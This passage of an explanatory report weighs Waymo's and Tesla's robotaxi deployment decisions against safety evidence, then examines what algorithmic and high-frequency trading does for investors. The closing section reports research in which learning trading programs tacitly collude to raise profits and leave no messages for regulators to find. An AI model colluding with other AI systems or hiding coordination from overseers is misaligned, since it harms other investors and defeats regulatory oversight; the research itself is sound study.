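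Tesla has even more at stake in robotaxis, although its service is much smaller. Musk said in 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla "being worth a lot of money and being worth basically zero". The investment firm ARK, which owns Tesla shares, estimated in 2024 that robotaxis would account for nearly 90 per cent of Tesla's value by 2029. Tesla was already worth about $1.5 trillion in November 2025, when its shareholders approved a new pay plan for Musk.

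Tesla's pay plan for Elon Musk offers him about 424 million shares in 12 portions. To earn each portion, he must meet one target for Tesla's market value, ranging from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, and one for its operations. One operational target is a million robotaxis in commercial service, and Musk can't collect the full award, worth up to about $1 trillion, without meeting it. The other operational targets cover cars delivered, software subscriptions, humanoid robots and profits. None of the targets measures safety. A bad crash could still cost Musk a great deal if investors reacted by driving down the share price, so the plan does reward safety somewhat, but only indirectly.

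Before Tesla's first robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, Musk wrote that the company was being "super paranoid about safety, so the date could shift". Tesla kept the date, and the cars carried passengers with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Having an employee on board was a real precaution, but it also let Tesla launch on time without first showing that the cars could operate without one, so the launch is consistent with either a safety motive or a commercial one.

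### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo had a commercial reason to offer freeway rides long before it did so. Lee (2025) describes a 2023 race across Phoenix in which a Tesla took the interstate and covered 21 miles in about 26 minutes, while a Waymo kept to city streets and took nearly 55. On trips like that, a car that avoids freeways can collect only about half as many fares in a day, and its passengers have good reason to book an Uber instead.

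Waymo introduced driverless freeway trips cautiously, starting with its own employees. Waymo (2024) announced the employee trips in Phoenix in January 2024 and wrote that freeways would be "especially important as we scale our operations to other cities". It opened freeway routes to some public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area 22 months later, on 12 November 2025. In *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025), Waymo promised to extend the routes to Austin and Atlanta. Insurance Journal reported in *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) that the service ran 24 hours a day and put Waymo in a better position to compete with ride-hailing companies and taxis.

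Whether Waymo expanded to freeways too early depends on whether evidence that only the company could see is enough. Waymo had almost two years of employee trips to learn from, and revenue alone would have favored a quicker launch. But outsiders had no evidence to check. In January 2026, Waymo cited a crash comparison to the state in support of a California permit that covered freeways and all speed limits. The safety claim was true of its older service, but the comparison covered only surface streets, a limit Waymo disclosed in a footnote.

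On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars learned about closures and responded to them. Then on 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognize the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. So the April measures had dealt with planned closures but not with the wider problem of recognizing closed lanes. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one passenger expected to die, and that Waymo offered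 three free rides.

The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Just before a holiday weekend, Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, so passengers could not take them to San Francisco's airport by freeway (SFist, 2026). A day earlier, it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of severe weather and cars driving into floodwater. Two weeks before that, Waymo had admitted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop.

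Waymo gave up holiday fares with the May pause, which is evidence that it put safety ahead of revenue, though weaker evidence if the company was mainly protecting its permits. Seven of its cars had just driven into roadworks in one region in a single day, and an injured construction worker could have cost Waymo far more than the fares from one weekend's airport trips.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that freeway routes reopened to passengers in Phoenix on 29 July, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow. Gizmodo quotes a company statement that service was returning everywhere, "including areas with construction".

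The five weeks between those two returns were probably too short to show on the road that the fix worked. The 13 entries that Waymo listed in its June recall happened on three days in the 27 weeks after the public launch. At that rate, Waymo should have expected about 0.55 such days between 25 June and 29 July if the new software did nothing, and the chance of having none was e^(−0.55), or about 58 per cent. Waymo could also test the software in simulation and on closed tracks, which may have justified more confidence, but it published no results.

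The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo listed eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the company updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes.

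On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. The DMV also cited a car that had tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

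It matters whether these incidents came before or after the latest update. Potter dates the closure that the department cited, on Route 101 near Burlingame, to 5 November. KQED places it in the week of 9 November, which would make it the same incident as the one involving three cars after the update. On either date, the June remedy had been in every car for more than four months.

The order became public on 17 November. Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in other states to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Two days later it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the repair. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something blocked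 the officer from view (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Waymo had finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

Waymo's conduct in October is the hardest part of this history to reconcile with the idea that the company follows its evidence. In April and May, it restricted freeway driving within about a day of each cluster of incidents. In the autumn, it had eight incidents over five weeks, all after a repair that was supposed to prevent them, and it kept carrying freeway passengers while it worked on another update. Even a few incidents were enough to show that the repair had not solved the problem, though eight separate mistakes may have seemed less urgent than seven in a day, and Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". This time, a regulator imposed the full stop in California.

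### The school-bus fix

The school-bus problem came from a software update, as Missy Cummings had suspected. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The update caused some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus to calculate that they were in its way and drive on while its red lights were still flashing.

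According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), most of the fleet received the software in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November without waiting for its next regular release. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. Its Safety Board decided on the recall in December, after considering factors including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

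The violations continued after what looks like a quick repair. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the repair had worked. According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the repair. In one of them, a Waymo in Austin stopped behind a bus, received help from a remote worker in Michigan and then drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. If the remote worker misjudged the scene, better software might not have prevented that incident.

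The timing of the incidents is weaker evidence against the correction than it seems. Waymo finished replacing the faulty software after about nine weeks of wide use, while the period afterwards included about 35 weeks of school. Even if the correction had halved the weekly number of violations, about two-thirds of all violations would have come after it. The growing fleet would push that share higher. To tell whether the correction helped, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Even a large improvement may not satisfy them, because the law requires a driver to stop every time.

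Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses during the 2025 school year. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo kept driving. This protected revenue at busy times of day, but there was also a safety argument for it. If riders had driven themselves or called an Uber instead, they would have been in cars that crash more often and whose drivers also illegally pass school buses. Waymo could have tested that argument by publishing how often its cars and human drivers broke the rule in Austin. Without those rates, parents had to take the company's word that the alternative was worse than a known fault.

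### The cost of waiting

The best case for deploying quickly is the same argument applied to the whole country. Human drivers kill people every day, so a delay that prevents a few robotaxi crashes could allow many more crashes by human drivers. Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote RAND's *Driving to Safety*, and David Groves tried to estimate this difference in a 2017 RAND report, *The Enemy of Good*.

Kalra and Groves compared a permissive approach, in which automated cars go on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, with a strict one, in which they have to be 75 or 90 per cent safer. They calculated road deaths under both in 500 possible futures, with different assumptions about things such as how quickly the cars improved and how quickly people adopted them. In the short term, the permissive approach saved more lives in nearly all of the futures, and in some it saved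 hundreds of thousands. Over the long term, the strict approach never led to fewer deaths, and in some futures it led to about half a million more.

Cars that are only 10 per cent safer than human drivers when they go on sale could save so many people because they would become safer and do more of the driving over time. In a simplified version of the model, human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and automated cars take over another 2 per cent of all driving each year after they go on sale. They start out 10 per cent safer than people and are 90 per cent safer ten years later. If they go on sale now, they prevent only about 80 deaths in the first year (40,000 × 0.02 × 0.10). After 20 years, they do 40 per cent of the driving and prevent 14,400 deaths a year (40,000 × 0.40 × 0.90).

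If the country instead waits ten years, until the cars are 90 per cent safer, then after 20 years they do only 20 per cent of the driving and prevent 7,200 deaths. By then the cars are equally safe under both policies, so the difference comes entirely from earlier adoption. Kalra and Groves add that cars may be hard to perfect without experience on public roads, in which case waiting would prevent even fewer deaths.

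Critics of rapid deployment argue that early failures could turn people against the whole technology. In the simplified model, if a scandal stopped adoption from growing for five years, automated cars would still do 30 per cent of the driving after 20 years and prevent 10,800 deaths a year. Growth would have to stop for ten years, about as long as the delay meant to avoid such a backlash, before early deployment did no better than waiting.

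So far, backlash has mostly fallen on the company that caused it. Cruise lost its California permit after its 2023 crash and never recovered, but Waymo kept growing. California's freeway order applies only to Waymo, which still provides more than half a million rides a week on other roads. After a worse accident, though, the public could lose trust in other companies' robotaxis too. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Nusca that people expect a robot to be "magnitudes safer" than a human. If he is right, robotaxis that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers could provoke a lasting backlash even while they save lives.

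A more serious weakness in the argument for speed is that it treats a car's safety as a single number. Waymo's cars might be far safer than human drivers on city streets and still be dangerous around roadworks. The danger would not appear in their crash rate until somebody got hurt. Suppose each of the 24 recorded entries into closed freeway lanes in 2026 had a 1 in 100 chance of killing a worker. The chance of at least one death would have been about 21 per cent, but the year would most likely have ended with no worker killed and the average crash rate looking as good as before.

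Waymo's headline figure covers only surface streets, so even a fatal crash in a freeway construction zone would not change it. When reporters asked about the November recalls, a Waymo spokesperson answered that the data "confirms that we're making roads safer". That is probably true of surface streets, but the figure doesn't cover the freeway construction zones that the closed-lane recall was about.

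Kalra and Groves also assume that somebody knows when the cars have become 10 per cent safer, but at the start nobody knows this for a new kind of road. Deploying on a guess could still save lives if the guess is good, but *The Enemy of Good* doesn't show that it would be. Freeways also offer less to gain, because human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile there than on other roads. And a company can launch on some roads while waiting on others. Waymo gave up its freeway routes in November and kept its surface-street service, so the public lost little of the safety benefit for which there was good evidence. The case for deploying quickly is strong for Waymo's city driving, but it doesn't extend to road types or weather conditions where there isn't yet evidence that the cars are safer.

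### Who profits from delay

New York City is the country's largest and most lucrative ride-hailing market, and Waymo can't operate there. In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) attributes this to opposition from Mayor Mamdani, labor unions and the taxi lobby. Taxi owners and drivers would lose fares to driverless cars no matter how safe the cars were. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxi pilots in the rest of New York State, but she withdrew the plan a month later after an outcry.

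There could also be safety reasons for delay. New York has snowy winters, and Waymo's California permit does not allow driverless operation when snow or ice has widely accumulated on the road. An opponent concerned about safety could ask for evidence on winter driving, or for service only in good weather. But at Waymo's reported rates, replacing 10 million miles of human driving on city streets would prevent about 31 injury crashes, a benefit that a complete ban would forgo. The true number for New York could be quite different, but a fair assessment of a ban would have to include it.

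The Teamsters (2026), whose members include truck drivers, sued to overturn California rules that allow companies to test driverless heavy trucks. Peter Finn, who co-chairs the union's California organization, argued that the danger seen in Waymo's incidents would be greater with 80,000-pound trucks at highway speeds. His point about highway speeds was reasonable, even though the union has jobs to protect and Waymo's crash record on city streets is good. The union made the argument in August, and the next series of closed-lane incidents began in October.

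Uber both competes with Waymo and sells Waymo rides. Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, reports that Uber has lobbied in Washington, DC, and New Jersey for a "hybrid network", in which any robotaxi service would have to offer human drivers on the same platform. One New Jersey draft would have reserved 85 per cent of rides for human drivers for three years. Uber already has the drivers and the app, but under such a rule its rivals would have to build a similar network or join Uber's.

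Uber justifies the rule by its benefits to the public, including work for drivers, transport for neglected neighborhoods and less congestion. Its executives have also drawn attention to safety. Denning (2026), in *Robotaxi war is at full-throttle!*, reports that Uber's chief technology officer posted a video of a "scary @Waymo moment" in April. In May its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, listed power cuts, school zones and firefighters among the problems for automated cars. All three had recently caused trouble for Waymo. Denning also notes that some of the largest one-day falls in Uber's share price have followed news that Waymo or Tesla was expanding.

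Khosrowshahi's examples were accurate, but Uber's proposed rule does not address them. A Waymo booked through a shared app would be just as likely to pass a school bus or enter a closed lane. A quota would reduce such incidents only by reducing the number of robotaxis, and it would restrict a safe fleet as much as a dangerous one. A company worried mainly about school buses would ask for a rule that specifically addressed them. Uber's proposal fits its commercial interest much better than its safety complaints, so the safety case for it deserves considerable skepticism.

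Waymo also lobbies, supporting the Washington bill that Uber opposes, which would allow robotaxis to run without a human safety driver. Denning describes a new Waymo advertising campaign that responds to worries about lost jobs by emphasizing rider safety. At a hearing on the bill, Waymo's representative conceded that robotaxis would cost jobs. Uber's representative pointed out that drivers spend their earnings and pay taxes in the city, while robotaxi profits go elsewhere. Much of the dispute was about who gets the money, which can't be resolved with crash data.

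### How evidence has changed the pace

Waymo seems to choose where to expand for commercial reasons, while safety evidence has affected when service starts and stops. The company needed freeway service to grow, but limited it to employees for 22 months before opening it to the public. In December 2025, it announced work on more than 20 further cities and recalled its software over school buses. That recall covered 3,067 cars and another in November 2026 covered 4,488, which suggests that the fleet grew by nearly half in a year of repeated repairs. Freeway service had also reached Austin by November, although that city was not among those affected by the May pause.

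A fleet can grow by half in a year without being reckless if the growth is on roads where its cars crash much less than people do. This reasoning does not extend to Waymo's freeway service, which the company reopened after a few weeks of driving with new software. When the incidents returned, Waymo tried another update before it stopped the service. Safety evidence affected the pace, but mostly after cars had already made mistakes in traffic. Tesla's choices are harder to interpret because it publishes much less, though its pay plan sets a deadline for market value and fleet size but not for safety.

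California has said Waymo must prove its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to the state's freeways. The order does not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo stopped freeway service voluntarily. Waymo could resume service there first and start earning from it again, or it could apply California's standard in those cities too. That decision will be better evidence of what sets its pace than its launch dates have been.

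## What does algorithmic trading do for investors, and what does it earn from them?

A trading firm may have only seconds to decide whether to keep buying while prices fall, whereas a robotaxi company can take a day or more to decide whether to suspend a service that is going wrong. The trading industry's associations say publicly that their members do keep buying when prices fall, and that they reduce what investors pay for each trade. Researchers have tested both claims against exchange records and found much stronger support for the claim about cost.

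### What trading firms say they provide

FIA EPTA, the European counterpart of FIA PTG, makes its case to European policymakers in *Tide of Change* (2024). It describes its members as "always ready to buy and sell" at low cost "regardless of market conditions", even when other traders withdraw, and gives the pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine as examples. Citing the fund manager Vanguard, it adds that cheaper trading can leave an average pensioner with up to 30 per cent more in an investment account over a lifetime.

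The 30 per cent gain requires large savings on a great deal of trading. Money invested for 40 years would have to earn an extra 0.66 percentage points a year (1.0066^40 ≈ 1.30). A fund that replaces its whole portfolio every year could achieve this by saving 0.33 per cent on each sale and each purchase. But an index fund that replaces only 5 per cent of its portfolio a year would save a twentieth as much, leaving its investors about 1.3 per cent better off after 40 years. Trading firms are also not the only reason trading has become cheaper. FIA EPTA (2025) itself told the European Commission that competition between exchanges had narrowed spreads.

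The association has a commercial reason to stress liquidity, because it wants regulators to reduce the capital its members must hold against losses. In February 2026, it told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that the current rules had "unduly constrained liquidity provision" at times when investors needed more of it (EPTA, 2026). This casts doubt on the claim that members provide liquidity regardless of market conditions. A firm could offer some liquidity in every market and still offer less than investors need, but that is a weaker promise than the one in the 2024 document.

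By contrast, Global Trading's *AFME says systemic prop firms need bank-like capital rules* reports that AFME, a trade association for banks, wants stricter rules for the largest trading firms. Banks compete with these firms, so each association is asking for rules that would help its own members.

### How a market maker earns the spread

A market maker is a trader who offers to buy and sell the same asset throughout the day. Suppose a share is worth $50.00, and a market maker offers to buy it at $49.98 and sell it at $50.02, a spread of four cents. If the share's value doesn't change, the market maker earns two cents on each share it buys or sells.

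Some customers know something the market maker doesn't, a problem economists call adverse selection. If one of them buys at $50.02 just before good news lifts the value to $50.10, the market maker loses eight cents a share. If this happens in one trade out of five, the loss cancels the two cents a share the market maker earns on each of the other four.

Suppose a faster computer lets the market maker update its prices in time to avoid half of these losses. It now loses on one trade in ten, so it can break even with a spread of two cents, earning one cent on each of nine trades and losing nine cents on the tenth. Automation can therefore make trading cheaper for everybody if competition forces market makers to pass on the saving.

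*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) provides good evidence that this happened. Algorithmic trading and liquidity had both grown for years, but that didn't show that one caused the other, so the economists studied a change at the New York Stock Exchange in early 2003. Until then, employees of specialist firms had published the best available price for each share by hand. The exchange automated this job for some shares earlier than others, which gave algorithms quicker feedback and led them to send more orders. After the switch, spreads on large companies' shares narrowed and losses from adverse selection fell, much as in the example above.

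Two other results support the industry's case less well. In their 2008 working version, Hendershott and colleagues found no significant effect for smaller companies, although their test was weaker there. They were also surprised to find that traders who supplied liquidity earned more per trade after the change. Investors paid less, but the suppliers kept part of the saving. They suggested that good algorithms took time and money to build, so the best ones faced little competition at first.

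The data come from 2001 to 2005 and cover every kind of trading algorithm, including programs that pension funds use to split up large orders. They are good evidence that replacing slow manual work with computers helped investors in large companies, but they don't show whether investors gained anything when computers' reaction times fell from thousandths of a second to millionths.

### How latency arbitrage works

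Suppose the same share trades on two exchanges, and a market maker offers to sell it at $50.02 on both. Heavy buying on the first exchange pushes the price there to $50.10. The offer on the second exchange is now out of date, and every firm with a fast connection knows it almost simultaneously. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while nine rival firms send orders to buy at the old price.

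The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker's cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. The other nine times, a rival buys from it at $50.02 and can sell at about $50.10. The market maker loses about eight cents a share even though it had the same information as its rivals. To cover such losses, it has to charge a wider spread, which ordinary investors pay.

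For years people disagreed about how much this mattered. The writer Michael Lewis called the stock market "rigged" in his 2014 book *Flash Boys*, while Bill Harts, who led a lobby group for high-frequency traders, called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". The argument was hard to settle because ordinary exchange records include only the messages that succeed. They show a trade at $50.02, but not the eight other firms that tried to buy or the market maker that tried to cancel.

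Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used records that include failed attempts to trade as well as successful ones. They obtained, through the FCA's legal powers, every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. When a firm tried to trade at a price that had just become unavailable, or tried to cancel an offer too late, the exchange sent a failure notice. They count a cluster of attempts in which some succeed and others fail as a race.

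The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races looked unprofitable one second later.

Profits from races came to 0.53 basis points of the value of all other trading. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent, so this is about 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase. Investors were paying an average spread of just over three basis points. If market makers no longer had to cover losses from races, the spread could fall by about 17 per cent (0.53/3.1). This assumes that they would pass on the whole saving, which liquidity suppliers in New York did not do after 2003. But the true cost of races could be higher, because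 a looser definition of a race doubled the share of trading volume involved.

In an earlier version of the study, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2020) wrote that ordinary households need not worry about the cost of these races when planning their savings. Large investors have more reason to care, because a pension fund that trades £1 billion of shares a year would pay about £53,000. The researchers estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, but this estimate extends nine weeks of British data to every other country, so it is much less certain than the London figures.

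Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They did 80 per cent of the trading against out-of-date prices but had posted only 42 per cent of those prices. So the fastest firms do make markets, as their trade associations say, but in these races they mostly took money from slower market makers.

### Why firms keep buying speed

All the fast firms would make more money if none of them spent anything on speed. Suppose two firms compete for $10 million a year in race profits, and a faster connection costs $3 million. If neither buys it, each wins half the races and earns $5 million. If only one buys it, that firm wins every race and earns $7 million after the cost, and the other earns nothing. If both buy it, they split the races and earn $2 million each.

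Each firm does better by buying the connection, whatever the other does. It earns $7 million rather than $5 million if its rival stays slow, and $2 million rather than nothing if its rival speeds up. So both firms buy it, spending $6 million between them, and each earns $2 million instead of the $5 million it would have earned if both had stayed slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone's best individual choice leaves them all worse off. A firm can truthfully say that it needs speed to protect its prices from rivals, but investors gain almost nothing when all the firms become faster.

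According to Aquilina and colleagues, the race for speed has led firms to use microwave links between trading centres and to seek space next to exchanges and on their rooftops. Most of the fall in trading costs had happened by the mid-2000s, before competition moved from thousandths of a second to millionths. The early gains from automation are therefore poor evidence that more speed is valuable today.

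An exchange could slow the race. In 2019 the American exchange Cboe EDGA proposed a speed bump, a short delay that would have given market makers time to update their prices before anyone could trade against them. FIA PTG (2019) urged the US Securities and Exchange Commission to reject it. The group said the delay would favor market makers at the expense of others, and noted that many of its own members could have used the protection.

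The group's argument may have served its own interest, in which case it doesn't deserve the extra trust usually given to an argument against interest. If the group's largest members resembled the six firms in London, they earned money by trading against out-of-date prices and stood to lose from the delay. According to FIA, the group also said it knew of no data showing that speed bumps benefit end investors. The first version of the London study appeared three months later. It measured the cost that speed bumps are meant to reduce, but didn't test speed bumps themselves.

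### Would batch auctions be better?

Eric Budish, one of the London study's researchers, had proposed a more thorough remedy with Peter Cramton and John Shim in 2015. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them together at a single price. It doesn't matter which order arrived first within the interval.

This helps the market maker in two ways. First, it usually has time to cancel an out-of-date offer before the auction closes. A rival that is ten millionths of a second faster has an advantage only if news breaks in the last ten millionths of a second of the interval, which is one part in 10,000 of its length. Second, if the market maker misses the deadline, its nine rivals have to bid against each other. They push the price from $50.02 towards $50.10, so the market maker gets close to the new value for its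 shares.

The main objection to batch auctions is that no new price can form between them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that batching replaces the costs of the speed race with the costs of slower price updates. The best real example is Taiwan, whose stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Liquidity improved for small and medium-sized companies, and their prices responded better to information. Large companies' prices became only slightly more efficient. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more than before.

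Taiwan's experience is weaker evidence against the 2015 proposal than it seems. By 2014 the exchange was holding auctions every five seconds, an interval 50 times as long as the proposed tenth of a second. News can go stale in five seconds, but few investors would notice a delay of a tenth of a second. Small companies' shares may also need more time to gather buyers and sellers, but the London races were most frequent in the shares of the largest companies.

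Europe already has auctions that run alongside continuous trading. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed them in 2019 and found that 99.9 per cent of orders took their price from other markets. As Aldridge points out, such auctions don't help discover prices. They also can't show how well batching would work if the main exchange adopted it, because traders would then have no continuous price to copy.

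Aldridge, who works at a private company, also ran simulations in which batch auctions did worse than ordinary exchanges, partly because urgent traders had to wait. But an average delay of a twentieth of a second would hurt few investors. Batch auctions are probably best suited to large companies' shares, where races are common and buyers are plentiful, but no major market has tried auctions at such short intervals on its main exchange.

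### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5 per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A large investor had been using an algorithm to sell futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. According to Benefits Canada, a pensions magazine, the algorithm was meant to limit its effect on the price by keeping its sales to about 9 per cent of trading volume.

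Setting an algorithm to sell 9% of trading volume is sensible on most days, because high volume usually means there are many buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands each minute, the algorithm sells 900. If fast traders then start reselling contracts to each other and volume triples, the algorithm sells 2,700 a minute even though no new investor wants to buy, and its sales push the price down faster.

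In a 2017 paper, Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors studied how different traders behaved that day. According to *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), Kirilenko and his co-authors found that high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour during the crash. Aldridge summarizes the same paper differently, writing that these traders didn't trigger the crash but amplified it.

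Both summaries can be right, because fast traders rarely hold many contracts for long. If they are willing to hold 3,000 contracts between them and an investor wants to sell 30,000, they buy the first 3,000 and then have to sell as quickly as they buy. They do this every day, and on most days slower investors are ready to buy the contracts. When those investors hold back, the same behaviour adds selling to a falling market, so the fast firms could make the crash worse without panicking or breaking a rule.

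### What market makers did in 148 sharp falls

One crash is a poor test of a general claim, but Bellia and colleagues identified 148 smaller falls in the shares of 37 large French companies in 2013. The average fall lasted nine and a half minutes and cut the share price by 1.35 per cent. The researchers could see which orders came from designated market makers, firms that paid the Paris exchange lower fees in return for agreeing to keep offering to buy and sell.

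In 121 of the falls, few other companies' shares were falling sharply at the same time, and the market makers generally did their job by buying while others sold. The other 27 falls happened on two days, when 13 or 14 companies' shares dropped together. On those days, the market makers traded normally at first but joined the selling as the fall went on. Slower investors, whom FIA EPTA portrays as the ones likely to withdraw, bought the shares instead.

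The market makers had good commercial reasons to sell. In an isolated fall, the investment banks' market makers together lost an average of about €2,800, while the exchange paid them only about €25 for the liquidity they supplied. Prices mostly stayed lower afterwards, so the sellers who started the falls tended to be right, and a market maker that kept buying would have lost money to better-informed traders.

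Still, the banks' market makers could probably have afforded to stay. At €2,800 each, the 27 widespread falls would have cost them about €76,000, or 1.4 per cent of the €5.5 million they made that year before fees. Even if each fall had cost five times as much, the total would have been about 7 per cent of what they made. But no firm had a reason to accept an avoidable loss. The agreement required the market makers to quote prices for 95 per cent of the trading day, so they could be absent for about 25 minutes, more than twice as long as the average fall.

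Their selling also affected other investors. In the widespread falls, prices overshot and then recovered by about 0.78 per cent on average. An investor who sold €10,000 of shares at the bottom got about €78 less than they would have a little later. By comparison, a three-basis-point spread on the same sale would cost €3.

The finding about widespread falls depends on two days in one market, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But Bellia and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jonathan Brogaard and co-authors that defined a sharp move differently and found the same pattern. High-frequency traders supplied liquidity on average, but stopped when several shares moved sharply at once. Together, the two results give good reason to doubt that trading firms provide liquidity in all market conditions.

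The claim can be true over weeks and still be false over minutes. FIA EPTA's members may well have kept trading through the pandemic, as FIA EPTA says, while also selling during the worst ten minutes of a particular day. If so, an asset manager that could wait until the afternoon would have found them dependable, but one that had to sell immediately would not.

Even shorter crashes have become more common in some shares. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, counted price moves of more than 0.8 per cent within a second and a half in 100 heavily traded American shares. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines alone had 444 on a single day in January 2021, during a surge of buying that caught out investors who had bet against certain shares. Without those 444, the total still nearly doubled.

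This doesn't show that fast traders caused the increase. The two samples had only 81 companies in common, and computers already did most of the trading in 2014. Henrichs and colleagues think the usual cause is a brief shortage of offers to buy or sell, which can happen when traders of any kind cancel their orders. But there would be fewer of these events if fast market makers reliably filled such shortages.

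### The cost to companies

Cheaper trading should help companies as well as investors. People will accept a lower return on a share they can easily sell, so a company with liquid shares can raise money more cheaply. But high-frequency trading can also make raising money more expensive. Fast firms tend to react to the same market-wide news, and their trades make different companies' shares move together. Investors can't protect themselves from this by owning many different shares, so they demand a higher return.

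Finance textbooks measure this sensitivity to the market with a number called beta. A share with a beta of 0.6 tends to move by 0.6 per cent when the market moves by 1 per cent. Suppose a safe government bond pays 4 per cent and investors want another 5 per cent for holding the whole market. The standard formula then gives 4 + 0.6 × 5, or 7 per cent, as this company's cost of equity, which is the return its shareholders require. If fast trading raises its beta to 0.7, the cost of equity rises to 7.5 per cent.

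Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues (2025) compared these two effects in *The speed premium*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Matteo Aquilina had also worked on the London study. The October 2026 version compares companies listed on Nasdaq, where a 2010 upgrade made trading faster, with similar companies on the New York Stock Exchange. More high-frequency trading raised the cost of capital on average, mainly for companies with low betas, but lowered it for companies with the most liquid shares.

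The October version also reports that companies with low betas cut investment after the upgrade, while those with the most liquid shares invested relatively more. This makes the paper the most serious challenge to the industry's claim that more liquidity always helps the wider economy. The researchers found similar effects on the Hong Kong exchange, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how American markets are organized.

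In the 2025 version, the researchers calculated the cost of equity from beta rather than observing what companies paid to raise money, so any rise in beta automatically raised the cost they reported. The changes in investment are therefore more convincing than the exact change in the cost of capital.

### When trading algorithms learn

Most of this evidence comes from programs that follow strategies people chose. Newer programs can learn a strategy by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Several such programs might learn to avoid competing with each other, and so take more money from other investors.

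In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which learning programs replaced traders who had private information. The programs earned more than they would have in a competitive market, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Prices also became less informative.

In the January version of the paper, Dou and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The first is a price trigger. Each program trades cautiously so that it doesn't reveal its information. If the price suddenly moves too much, the programs treat this as a sign that one of them has traded too aggressively, and they all trade aggressively for a while. This wipes out the extra profit, so no program gains by trading more aggressively than the others. The trigger works when the market is calm enough for the programs to distinguish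 aggressive trading from chance price movements.

The second way requires no punishment. Suppose a program tries trading aggressively, which would be profitable on average, but loses money the first few times through bad luck. It then drops the strategy without testing it enough to correct that first result. If all the programs do this, they all trade less aggressively and earn more. The researchers call this over-pruning. A regulator looking for threats or messages between the programs would find none.

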